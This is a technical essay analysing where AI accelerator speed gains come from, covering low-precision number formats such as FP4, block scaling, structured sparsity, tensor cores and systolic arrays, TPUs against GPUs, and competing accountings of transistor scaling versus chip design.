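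On the H100, moving from ordinary FP32 circuits to matrix units running TF32 makes arithmetic about 7 times faster. Moving to 16 bits and then to 8 only doubles the speed each time, so most of the chip's 30-fold gain comes before the numbers are reduced to 16 bits.

Some of that first step comes from TF32's shorter fraction. The rest comes from matrix units, which spread the overhead of each instruction over many operations, and from other changes that Epoch lists, such as data compression and the removal of surplus buffers. Epoch also thinks Nvidia probably optimised the H100 for the shorter formats, which would make FP32 look slow. Its averages are therefore a fair guide to what a programmer gains by switching formats, but they greatly overstate how much of that gain comes from using fewer bits.

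### Adding in a longer format

Rounding causes the largest errors when a chip adds many small numbers to a large total. BF16 has eight significant bits, so it can represent 256 but not 257. If a chip starts a BF16 total at zero and adds 1 a thousand times, the total stops growing at 256.

The usual remedy, called mixed precision, is to multiply in a short format and add in a long one. Google's TPU v2 multiplied in BF16 and added in FP32, according to a 2019 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply in FP4 and add in FP32. Training software also keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, because a single training step often changes a weight by an amount too small for a short format to represent.

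Nvidia ran into this problem while training the large open language model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To reduce communication between chips, its engineers had switched from FP32 to BF16 for adding up the output layer's gradients (the corrections that training computes for each weight). After about 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model started getting worse. Nvidia concluded that BF16 had rounded away the contribution from one part of the model. Training recovered after the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and returned to adding in FP32.

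### Block scaling

FP4 also has a narrow range, which wider addition doesn't fix. Many weights are far smaller than 0.5, the smallest positive value in FP4, and would round to zero. Chips therefore store numbers in small blocks, and the numbers in each block share a scale factor.

Suppose a block contains 0.060, −0.027, 0.011 and 0.002. In plain FP4, all four round to zero. Dividing the largest by 6, the largest FP4 value, gives a scale of 0.01. The software divides every number by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest FP4 value, and the chip multiplies by the scale when it uses the rounded number.

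| Original | Divided by 0.01 | Stored in FP4 | Restored | Restored with a scale of 1/64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.060 | 0.0625 |
| −0.027 | −2.7 | −3 | −0.030 | −0.0234 |
| 0.011 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.0078 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a scale that must be a power of two, as in MXFP4, an industry-standard format with blocks of 32 numbers. The next power of two above 0.01 is 1/64, or about 0.0156. The largest number is then stored as 4 instead of 6, so the top of the range goes unused, and the error on 0.011 grows from 9% to 29%.

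Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale in FP8, which can come much closer to 0.01. A further FP32 scale covers the whole array. Including each block's 8-bit scale, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) estimates that FP8 scales also make a matrix unit 12.6% larger than power-of-two scales do. *MFSA* (2026) reports that supporting both formats in one design takes 11.8% more area and 7.3% more power.

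Block scaling fails when one number is much larger than its neighbours. If the first number in the example were 6, the scale would be 1 and the other three would become zero. Smaller blocks reduce this error because fewer numbers share a scale with each outlier.

Nvidia's training method also mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, by replacing them with scaled sums and differences. The pair 8 and 0, for example, becomes 5.7 and 5.7, which are easier to store together. Applying the same mix to both matrices in a multiplication leaves their product unchanged. The method rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. It turns 0.2 into 0.5 with a probability of 40% and into 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0.

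### Training in 8 and 4 bits

FP8 training is now routine, and Nvidia uses it as the baseline for judging FP4. FP8 speeds up arithmetic and also saves memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a saving of about 16 gigabytes per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

Researchers usually test FP4 by comparing a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, with that of a similar model trained in a longer format. Nvidia did this first with a model of 12 billion parameters (weights). Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, then combined the best parts of several methods. At AMD, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, simulated MXFP4 rounding on chips that did the arithmetic in longer formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared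 six variants of 4-bit training.

| Work | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | below 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 / MXFP4 | about 1.5% / 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 1.2% |
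| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | under 0.4% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | both | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion | about 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |

All comparisons except the first are with BF16. The differences in loss look small, and scores on most tests of ability barely differ. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 version. Its average on coding tests was nearly three points lower than the FP8 version's, a gap Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

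The Nemotron result is the most impressive for its scale but also the least direct. Nvidia switched copies of the 550-billion-parameter model to BF16 at three points, trained each for another 74 billion tokens, and measured how much the loss improved, rather than training a second model entirely in BF16. Earlier work found that such a switch recovers most, but not necessarily all, of the lost accuracy, so the true gap could be larger than measured. A second breakdown in training, at about 16 trillion tokens, probably wasn't caused by FP4, since switching to BF16 didn't prevent it.

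The AMD result is encouraging but rests on a very short run. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods didn't stabilize until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. Their 8-billion-parameter model also broke down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used FP4. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this, so "4-bit training" still means using a mixture of formats.

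Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter test offers a way to estimate how much more training would make up for the extra loss. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, and the gap between them was about one percentage point of loss. At that rate, making up a 0.4% gap would take about 13% more training, and a 1.2% gap about 45% more. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this estimate. Their 0.2% gap came with 5% more steps to reach a target loss, though 5% was also the smallest difference their schedule of tests could detect.

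These drawbacks matter because the speed-up in practice can be modest. Nvidia rates FP4 at four to six times the speed of BF16 on its Blackwell chips. Yet *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, reports that training as a whole ran only about 20% faster than in BF16. This would happen if about a fifth of the work became four times faster and the rest didn't change. A gap of 1.2% could erase such a gain. The Dory team planned to finish training in BF16, which Nvidia found closes much of the gap. Larger models probably gain more speed because big matrix multiplications take up more of their training time.

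### Running models in 4 bits

Narrow formats are easier to use for running a finished model than for training one, because there are no gradients to preserve. After training, Nvidia converted Nemotron 3 Ultra to a combination of formats averaging 5.03 bits per number. The model is a mixture of experts, so its layers contain many separate blocks of weights and each token passes through only a few of them. Nvidia stored most of these blocks in NVFP4, some other layers in FP8 and the most sensitive layers in BF16.

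Of 18 test scores that Nvidia compared with the BF16 version, 8 rose and 10 fell. Among tests scored as percentages, the largest drops were about 3 points, in web browsing and in avoiding made-up answers. Nvidia used different versions of its serving software for the two sets of scores, so the number formats may not explain every difference. In an earlier trial, cutting from 5.03 bits to 4.85 lowered the score on a long-document test from 64.7% to 62.3%, while using more than 5.03 bits did not clearly help.

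*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another approach. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its largest model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens and adapted it to MXFP4 weights during the final stages of training. The inputs multiplied by those weights stay in FP8, and DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. The shorter weights therefore save memory and data movement, but the calculations don't yet run at the FP4 peak speed listed on the data sheet.

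### Skipping zeros

Structured sparsity raises a chip's advertised peak performance by skipping zeros rather than shortening numbers. Consider the weights 0.5, 0, 0 and −2 with the inputs 3, 7, 1 and 4. Normally the chip does four multiply-and-adds, two of which contribute nothing. With sparsity, it stores only 0.5 and −2, along with their positions, and uses those positions to pick out the matching inputs, 3 and 4. It then gets the same answer, −6.5, with two multiply-and-adds.

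The advertised speed still includes all four multiplications in each group, so it doubles although the chip does no more multiplications per second. The fixed pattern of two zeros in every four makes skipping zeros practical because every group takes the same time, whereas zeros in random places would leave some circuits idle while others finished. Trained networks don't naturally have this pattern, so developers have to set the two smallest weights in each group to zero and usually retrain the network to recover accuracy.

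There is little public data on how many models in use have been pruned this way. Nvidia has more reason than most to prune its models, but its recipe for converting Nemotron 3 Ultra changes only the number formats. Large models can also skip work more simply, by using only some of their parameters for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion, and DeepSeek's largest model uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%. Because these models skip whole blocks of parameters, the remaining arithmetic is dense and needs no special circuits. The dense peak is therefore probably the right one to use for them.

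### How many halvings are left

Nvidia's chips went from 32-bit numbers on the K20X in 2012 to 4-bit numbers on the B200 in 2024, which took three halvings. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each doubled the speed, the two would make chips four times faster, equal to about two years of growth at the rate Nvidia's advertised peak speeds have risen.

The real gain would probably be smaller. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, a 4-bit format needs 4.5 bits per number, a 2-bit format needs 2.5 and a 1-bit format needs 1.5, so two halvings would cut the data a chip has to move by a factor of three rather than four. The circuits would also shrink less. An FP4 multiplier already needs only 4 one-bit products, down from 576 for FP32, and *LLM-FP4* (2023) found that in short floating-point formats the adder takes up more area than the multiplier.

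Loss of accuracy may keep number formats from getting much narrower. Four-bit training still breaks down unless some layers keep longer numbers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra lost accuracy on long documents when its numbers averaged just under 5 bits. Amazon plans for Trainium4 to get more precision out of 4 bits rather than use fewer.

Structured sparsity was also a one-time doubling, unless developers can make models work with even fewer non-zero weights, which Dally lists as a direction for future chips. Nvidia's advertised peak doubled about 12 times between the K20X and the B200. Three of those doublings came directly from shorter numbers and one from sparsity, so about a third came from sources that are now nearly exhausted. Users may keep seeing speed gains for longer than advertised peaks keep rising because, as the Dory and DeepSeek models show, much software doesn't yet take full advantage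 of the 4-bit speed that chips already have.

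## Matrix units and the gain from specialised design

Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy, but a processor also uses energy to handle each instruction. On an ordinary processor, this overhead is far larger than the energy used for the arithmetic. Matrix units reduce the overhead per operation by doing dozens or hundreds of operations with each instruction.

### What an instruction costs

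To add two numbers, a processor first fetches the instruction from a small memory on the chip. It then decodes the instruction to determine which circuit to use and where the inputs are. Next it fetches the inputs, or operands, from registers, which are tiny stores beside the arithmetic circuits. Finally, it adds the numbers and writes the result back to a register.

In *Hardware Accelerators for DNNs*, Sentieys breaks down the 91 picojoules (pJ) that a general-purpose processor uses per instruction. About 21 pJ goes to the instruction memory, 17 to fetching and decoding, 13 to registers and 5 to the data memory. The remaining 35 pJ goes to the datapath, the part that contains the arithmetic circuits. Even this last share is far more than the 0.05 pJ Sentieys lists for a 32-bit addition.

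Faster processors waste more energy because they also predict which instructions are coming and reorder them to avoid waiting. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that an addition instruction on ARM's A-15 processor uses over 250 pJ, about 4,000 times the energy of the addition itself.

GPUs have simpler cores. Dally's 2023 presentation put the energy overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 pJ, based on figures for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. This covers fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its operands. The table adds this overhead to the energy used for arithmetic in four instructions.

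| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Total energy | Overhead, share of total | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 95% | 15.8 pJ |
| Four 16-bit multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 83% | 4.5 pJ |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 21% | 1.09 pJ |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 190 pJ | 16% | 0.19 pJ |

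Dally's own percentages are harder to compare. He lists an overhead of 2,000% for the single multiply-and-add and 22% for the 16-bit matrix instruction. The first figure is the overhead divided by the arithmetic (30/1.5), but the second is roughly the overhead divided by the total (30/140). Dividing by the arithmetic instead would make the second figure 27%.

The 16-bit matrix instruction uses 4.4 times as much energy as the single multiply-and-add but does 64 times as much work, so energy per operation falls by a factor of 14. That is close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally attributes to complex instructions in Nvidia's thousandfold speed gain. The 8-bit instruction uses about a sixth as much energy per operation as the 16-bit one, mostly because arithmetic on shorter numbers takes less energy.

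These results depend on counting the operations correctly. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, give 64 multiplications and 64 additions for the 16-bit matrix instruction. Dally's list of energy per operation supports this count. A 16-bit multiplication uses 1.1 pJ, and a floating-point addition uses 0.4 pJ at 16 bits or 0.9 pJ at 32 bits, so 64 of each would use between 96 and 128 pJ. The same calculation for the 8-bit instruction gives 154 pJ, close to Dally's figure of 160 pJ.

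A GPU also shares each instruction among a group of 32 threads (copies of the same program). According to Modal's *GPU Glossary*, a later 16-bit matrix instruction does 2,048 multiply-and-adds for the whole group. That is 64 per thread, the same number as in the table. If Dally's 30 pJ doesn't account for this sharing, the overhead per thread is lower than the table shows, especially for the simplest instruction.

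### Tensor cores

Nvidia's first tensor core, introduced with the V100 in 2017, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. Each of the 16 outputs needs four multiply-and-adds, and Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the core does all 64 in one clock tick. Done separately, each multiply-and-add would require reading three numbers, or 192 in all. The tensor core reads only the 48 numbers in the three matrices, and it also has fewer instructions to fetch and decode.

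Nvidia's peak 16-bit speed rose 5.9-fold from the P100 of 2016 to the V100. The V100's tensor cores account for a factor of four, because they do 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as its ordinary cores. Each tensor core in the A100 of 2020 did 256 multiply-adds per clock cycle, up from 64 in the V100.

Specialisation also has a drawback, because silicon used for matrix units can't be used for anything else. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, has fallen since the H100. The B300 of 2025 has fewer than eight 64-bit cores in each of its processor blocks, compared with 32 in the A100.

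Dally, Keckler and Kirk describe the remaining instruction overhead as negligible, which seems too strong if it is still a fifth of the energy. *Virgo* (2024) proposes reducing this overhead further by moving the matrix unit out of the individual core and sharing it among a cluster of cores. The shared unit can work on larger matrices than a tensor core inside a core, which is limited to those that fit in that core's registers, so the chip handles fewer instructions for the same arithmetic.

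### Systolic arrays

Google's TPU uses a different kind of matrix unit called a systolic array, a grid of cells that each do one multiply-and-add per clock tick and pass numbers to their neighbours. In the TPU, each cell holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, while running totals move down.

For example, suppose a grid of four cells holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. Two lists of inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), pass through it. The first number in each list enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one tick later so that its products are added to the right running totals.

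| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = 23 | – |
| 3 | – | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = 31 | 6 × 4 + 10 = 34 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 8 × 4 + 14 = 46 |

The bottom row outputs 23 and 34 for the first list and 31 and 46 for the second. On tick 2, for example, the bottom-left cell multiplies 6 by its weight and adds the 5 that the cell above produced on tick 1.

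Half the cells are idle on average in this example, because two lists are too few to fill the grid. A thousand lists would take 1,002 ticks and keep the cells busy 99.8% of the time. The chip also reads each input from memory only once, although two cells use it. In a grid 256 cells wide, 256 cells use each input. Google chose the design for this reuse, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

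*AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) argues that a systolic array packs multiply-and-add circuits more densely than a GPU does, but that its square shape makes it hard to scale up. Google's engineers found this problem when they modelled a larger version of their array. One of their networks used a matrix of 600 × 600 weights. A 256 × 256 array covers it in nine steps of 2 microseconds each, or 18 microseconds in total. A 512 × 512 array needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, so the total is 32 microseconds. The four larger blocks cover 1,024 × 1,024 cells, about two-thirds of which do no useful work.

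### Google's first TPU

Google started work on its Tensor Processing Unit in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double the computing power of its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. It designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip and compares it with two others Google was using in 2015.

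The TPU only ran networks that had already been trained. It had 65,536 cells in a 256 × 256 array, each working on 8-bit integers. At 700 megahertz and two operations per cell per clock cycle, its peak was 92 trillion operations per second. A single 12-byte instruction could send 200 lists of inputs through the array, performing about 13 million multiply-and-adds. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip's area.

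The comparison covered six networks that accounted for 95% of neural network use in Google's data centres. Speeds are per die, and performance per watt is for whole servers. In each range, the lower number is the geometric mean across the six networks, and the higher number is a mean weighted by how much Google used each one.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80 GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
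| Peak, trillion operations/s | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Power per die when busy | 145 W | 98 W | 40 W |
| Speed | 1× | 1.1–1.9× | 14.5–29.2× |
| Performance per watt, including host | 1× | 1.2–2.1× | 17–34× |
| Performance per watt, excluding host | 1× | 1.7–2.9× | 41–83× |

The study's headline figure, that the TPU did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt, excludes the power used by the host server. Google used this measure to justify building the chip. But the TPU couldn't run without a host, so figures that include the host's power are a better guide to the saving on a whole server. With that power included, the TPU was 14 to 16 times as efficient as the GPU.

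The gain also varied by network, with one running 60 times as fast on the TPU as on the GPU and another running no faster. On average the TPU reached only 23% of its peak speed, mainly because it spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

It is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the systolic array, because the K80 had neither matrix units nor fast 8-bit arithmetic. The TPU used 8-bit integers, and Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying these can take a sixth of the energy and area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

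Google's need for quick answers also put the GPU at a disadvantage. Chips are more efficient when they process many requests together, but that makes each user wait longer. On one network with a limit of 7 milliseconds, the K80 reached 37% of its own maximum throughput, compared with 80% for the TPU. Google had also switched off a mode that raised the GPU's clock speed, because using it would have meant fitting fewer GPUs in each server. These conditions were fair for Google's own purchasing decision, but results obtained under them don't measure the general gain from specialised design.

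### TPUs and Trainium against GPUs

Nvidia's tensor cores, which arrived the same year as Google's study, removed much of this advantage. Dally and colleagues estimated in 2020 that arithmetic took 77% of the energy of a 16-bit matrix instruction and 87% of an 8-bit one. Even if a dedicated chip such as a TPU eliminated all the other energy use, it could therefore do at most 1.3 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, or 1.15 times as many 8-bit ones. Google had measured a gain of 14 to 16 times over a GPU without matrix units.

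Dally has an interest in showing that GPUs can match dedicated chips, and this limit applies only to the matrix multiplication. On a complete image-recognition network, the dedicated Goya chip from Habana, later owned by Intel, processed about 150 images per joule, compared with 71 for Nvidia's T4, so a T4 buyer would have paid for about twice as much electricity per image. Dally and colleagues attribute the gap to the T4's less efficient type of memory, because the two chips were nearly equal in arithmetic per watt.

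Their example from genetics still supports the main point. A dedicated chip was 64 times as efficient as the GPU at running a method for comparing DNA sequences, for which the GPU had no special instruction. For neural networks, where the GPU had a special instruction, the dedicated chip was only about twice as efficient.

In 2015, the peak speed of Google's TPU was 33 times that of an Nvidia K80 die. In late 2026, Nvidia's Rubin has a peak dense 8-bit speed 3.8 times that of Google's Ironwood and seven times that of Amazon's Trainium3. But Google and Amazon link many smaller chips together, so peak speed per chip doesn't show which design is more efficient.

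Reuther and colleagues still rate TPUs and similar chips above GPUs for operations per watt but below them for flexibility, though these are broad ratings rather than measurements. Software for a TPU-style chip has to set in advance where each piece of the model will go. This often makes the program run more efficiently, but adapting it takes minutes rather than seconds, and switching models means reloading the chip. The boundary between the two types is blurred, since the survey puts Nvidia's tensor cores in the same category as TPUs.

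GPUs remain ahead commercially. Reuther and colleagues found in 2025 that Nvidia still dominated sales of AI accelerators for data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPU sales above 90%, though that figure excludes TPUs and Trainium.

### Whether specialisation is a one-time gain

A chip designer can replace single multiply-and-adds with matrix instructions only once. By Dally's figures, removing all the remaining overhead would cut the energy of a 16-bit operation from 1.09 pJ to 0.86 pJ. The chip could then do 1.27 times as many operations on the same power, whereas the first matrix instruction allowed 14 times as many.

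Fuchs and Wentzlaff make a broader version of this argument in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019). Designers can arrange a given computation on a fixed number of transistors in only so many ways, so they eventually get close to the best one. After that, a specialised chip can improve only by using better transistors.

To test this, they used the data sheets of about 2,600 processors to estimate how much faster a chip should become from more and better transistors alone. They divided the actual gain by this estimate to get what they call the chip specialisation return. A return of 2 means that better design doubled performance on top of what the transistors contributed.

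| Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | up to 64× | below 1× for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games, five tests | 4.2× to 5.9× | 0.95× to 1.44× |

In Bitcoin mining, transistors accounted for a factor of 307 in speed per square millimetre of chip, and the return from specialisation didn't improve in the last two years of the data. Among video decoders, the fastest had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, but the newer designs used theirs less effectively.

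These are strong results, but AI may be a different kind of problem. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, explains that Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed function, which leaves little to improve after the first good design. Neural networks keep changing, and they tolerate shortcuts, such as low-precision arithmetic, that would make a Bitcoin calculation wrong. SIGARCH attributes much of the gain in GPU graphics to adding parallel circuits, which requires more transistors, and this explanation fits AI better.

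Dividing the gain in speed by the gain in transistor count gives a rough version of the same calculation for Nvidia's AI chips. From the K20X to the H100, dense bit-weighted speed rose 127-fold and transistor count 11-fold, so speed per transistor rose about 11-fold in ten years. From the H100 to Rubin, it rose 2.1-fold in about four years. Its doubling time thus lengthened from 2.8 years to four. For 16-bit matrix arithmetic alone, speed per transistor fell slightly between the H100 and Rubin, so design has recently added speed only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Unlike Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method, this calculation ignores changes in clock speed, so it credits design with some of the gain from better transistors.

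Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, offers a different reason to expect a limit. Amdahl's original 1967 law limits a program to a tenfold speedup, however many processors it has, if a tenth of the program has to run one step at a time. Lu asks instead how much of a chip should go to specialised circuits when the work keeps changing.

Let S be the share of the work where more computing keeps improving the results. Lu assumes that this share has to run on programmable circuits, because its methods change too quickly to build into hardware. The rest can run on specialised circuits that are R times as efficient. If a fraction x of the chip is specialised, the running time is:

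T(x) = (1 − S) / (1 + (R − 1)x) + S / (1 − x)

With no specialised circuits, T is 1. Converting a small fraction x of the chip shortens the first part by about (1 − S)(R − 1)x and lengthens the second by about Sx. The change is worthwhile only if the saving is larger than the loss, which simplifies to:

S < 1 − 1/R

If S is 50% and specialised circuits are ten times as efficient, specialising a sixth of the chip is best and cuts the running time by 20%. Specialised circuits are worth including only if they are more than ten times as efficient when S is 90%, or more than 20 times as efficient when S is 95%.

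Lu's model is simple, and Lu doesn't measure S or R for any real chip. The conclusion also depends heavily on what counts as programmable. Matrix multiplication is central to the AI work that keeps growing, yet it runs on specialised circuits. Lu counts matrix units as part of the modern programmable chip because they can run many different AI models. The argument is therefore against circuits for one particular AI model or technique, and it doesn't show that matrix units were a mistake or that they can't improve.

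Lu's model helps to explain why GPUs have held their position. If a dedicated chip saves at most 23% of the energy, as Dally and colleagues estimate for 16-bit multiplication, it can do at most about 1.3 times as much work as a GPU for the same energy. In Lu's model, the extra specialisation is then worthwhile only if less than 23% of the work keeps changing, which is unlikely in a field that moves as fast as AI.

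Dally was more optimistic about design in a May 2026 lecture hosted by the National University of Singapore (NUS). NUS (2026) quotes him as saying that shrinking transistors brings diminishing returns and that "more of the gains are coming from architecture rather than process technology". He described good architecture as finding instructions complex enough to spread the overhead but general enough for almost any application.

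Dally's claim is compatible with much of what Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue, because it concerns architecture's share of the gains. That share can grow simply because transistors are improving more slowly, even if design is also contributing less than it used to. They disagree about how much more design can contribute. In Dally's favour, Reuther and colleagues report that chips from the company Groq, made with an old 12-nanometre process, often outperform rivals made with newer ones. Good design can evidently still make up for older transistors, but this doesn't show that it can keep improving chips as fast as it did when matrix units were new. Dally's own figures suggest that further savings on instruction overhead will be small. He also expects gains from number formats shorter than FP4, but FP4's four bits can be halved only twice.

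## What transistor scaling itself contributed

Dally has quantified the claim that most of the recent gains come from design. He split the thousandfold gain from the K20X to the H100 into four factors in 2023 and extended the split to the B200 in 2024.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Matrix and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
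| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800×, rounded to 5,000× |

Between the H100 and the B200, number formats contributed a factor of 2, the manufacturing process 1.2 and die size 2. Multiplied together, these give 4.8, close to the fivefold increase in advertised speed.

Manufacturing accounts for a small part of the gain in both columns. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and manufacturing's 2.5× is about 1.3 of them. *IEEE Spectrum*'s report on the 2023 talk, which StatNano (2023) reprinted, labels this factor "Moore's Law". The label is confusing because Moore's Law is about transistor counts, and the H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X.

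### What the process factor measures

Dally explained the method in his 2026 Singapore lecture, transcribed in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He credited the manufacturing process with the improvement in performance per watt. The process names went from 28 nanometres to 4, so he would have expected about a sevenfold gain, but Nvidia got a threefold one. He said the names are "a little bit made up" and that the metal pitch (the spacing of the wires) shrank by a factor of slightly less than three.

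The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on area, so shrinking the pitch by slightly less than a factor of three in each direction should raise density by slightly less than a factor of nine. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres for the K20X's generation and 80 billion on 814 square milletres for the H100. Density therefore rose from 12.9 million to 98.3 million transistors per square millimetre, or 7.6 times, which roughly matches the expected increase.

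The factor of 2.5 or 3 is an estimate of how much more work better transistors allow with the same power. It excludes the increase in how many transistors fit on a chip.

TSMC's own figures give a rough check on Dally's. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, multiplied together the power savings that TSMC had announced for each process from 28 nanometres to 2, and got a total reduction of less than ninefold. The last two steps, with savings of 34% and 30%, account for a factor of 2.2. That leaves at most about a fourfold reduction from 28 to 5 nanometres, somewhat more than Dally's figure. SemiWiki reports a far larger TSMC claim, a gain of more than 140 times in "energy-efficient compute" from 28 nanometres to 2, but this presumably includes a lot besides the transistors.

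Dally's list also mixes speed with efficiency, which is a bigger problem. His 2024 presentation gives a 5,000-fold gain in speed but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so power per GPU rose about fourfold, yet the list has no factor for power. If formats, instructions, process and sparsity were all efficiency gains, they would multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the gain Dally reports. At least one of them must be too large or include some speed that Nvidia gained by using more power. The format factor is a likely candidate, since multipliers shrink faster than advertised speed rises as number formats get narrower.

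### A second accounting

There is more than one reasonable way to calculate how much transistor scaling contributed. By Dally's estimate, Nvidia's 2012 design would have run about 2.5 times as fast on the same power if it had been made with the H100's process. Another way is to consider building the H100 with 2012 transistors. At the K20X's density, its 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,200 square millimetres. A die of the H100's actual size would hold only 13% of the design, so by this measure denser transistors contributed a factor of 7.6, before any change in clock speed.

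The answers differ because the causes depend on each other. Matrix units are made of transistors, and without the extra transistors Nvidia would have had to remove something else to make room for these units. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) argues more generally that much of the benefit of specialisation comes from optimising a problem within a chip's transistor budget, so the benefit runs out if the budget stops growing.

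One can also start from the transistors and see what is left for design:

operations per second = transistors × clock frequency × operations per transistor per tick

The K20X has 2,688 cores running at 732 megahertz. Each core performs two operations per clock cycle, which gives the 3.94 trillion operations per second at the start of Dally's chart. *H100 white paper*, a summary of Nvidia's documentation, lists the H100's clock speed as 1.78 gigahertz. The next table uses these figures to break down the advertised gain.

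| Source of gain, K20X to H100 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 7.6× | 2.9 |
| Die area | 1.5× | 0.6 |
| Clock frequency | 2.4× | 1.3 |
| Fewer bits per number | 4× | 2.0 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 1.0 |
| Other gains in operations per transistor per tick | 4.6× | 2.2 |
| Product | 1,015× | 10.0 |

Both tables describe the same two chips. Transistors and clock speed account for a factor of 27, or nearly half of the doublings, in one table, while Dally's process factor accounts for about an eighth of the doublings in the other.

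The second accounting overstates the transistors' contribution, however, because it ignores power. If the H100's transistors switched as often per clock cycle as the K20X's, the chip would do 27 times as much switching per second. Each switch takes perhaps 2.5 times less energy, so the H100 would need about 11 times the K20X's 235 watts, or roughly 2,600 watts, but it is rated for 700. The share of its transistors that can switch in an average clock cycle is therefore only about a quarter of the K20X's.

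Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part of a chip that has to stay off. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes specialised circuits as a way to cope with this limit, because a chip can switch them on for the work they suit and leave them off the rest of the time. The H100 can do useful work with so many transistors partly because its matrix units do more arithmetic each time a transistor switches.

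Comparing successive chips separates the causes better than either table does. From the P100 to the V100, transistor density rose only 3%, because the two manufacturing processes were nearly the same. Peak 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 5.9 while the transistor count rose by a factor of only 1.4, which strongly supports Dally's argument.

From the V100 to the A100, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from having more transistors, which a much denser process made possible on a die of about the same size. Dense 16-bit matrix speed rose by a factor of 2.5 and the transistor count by a factor of 2.6, while the clock slowed by 8%.

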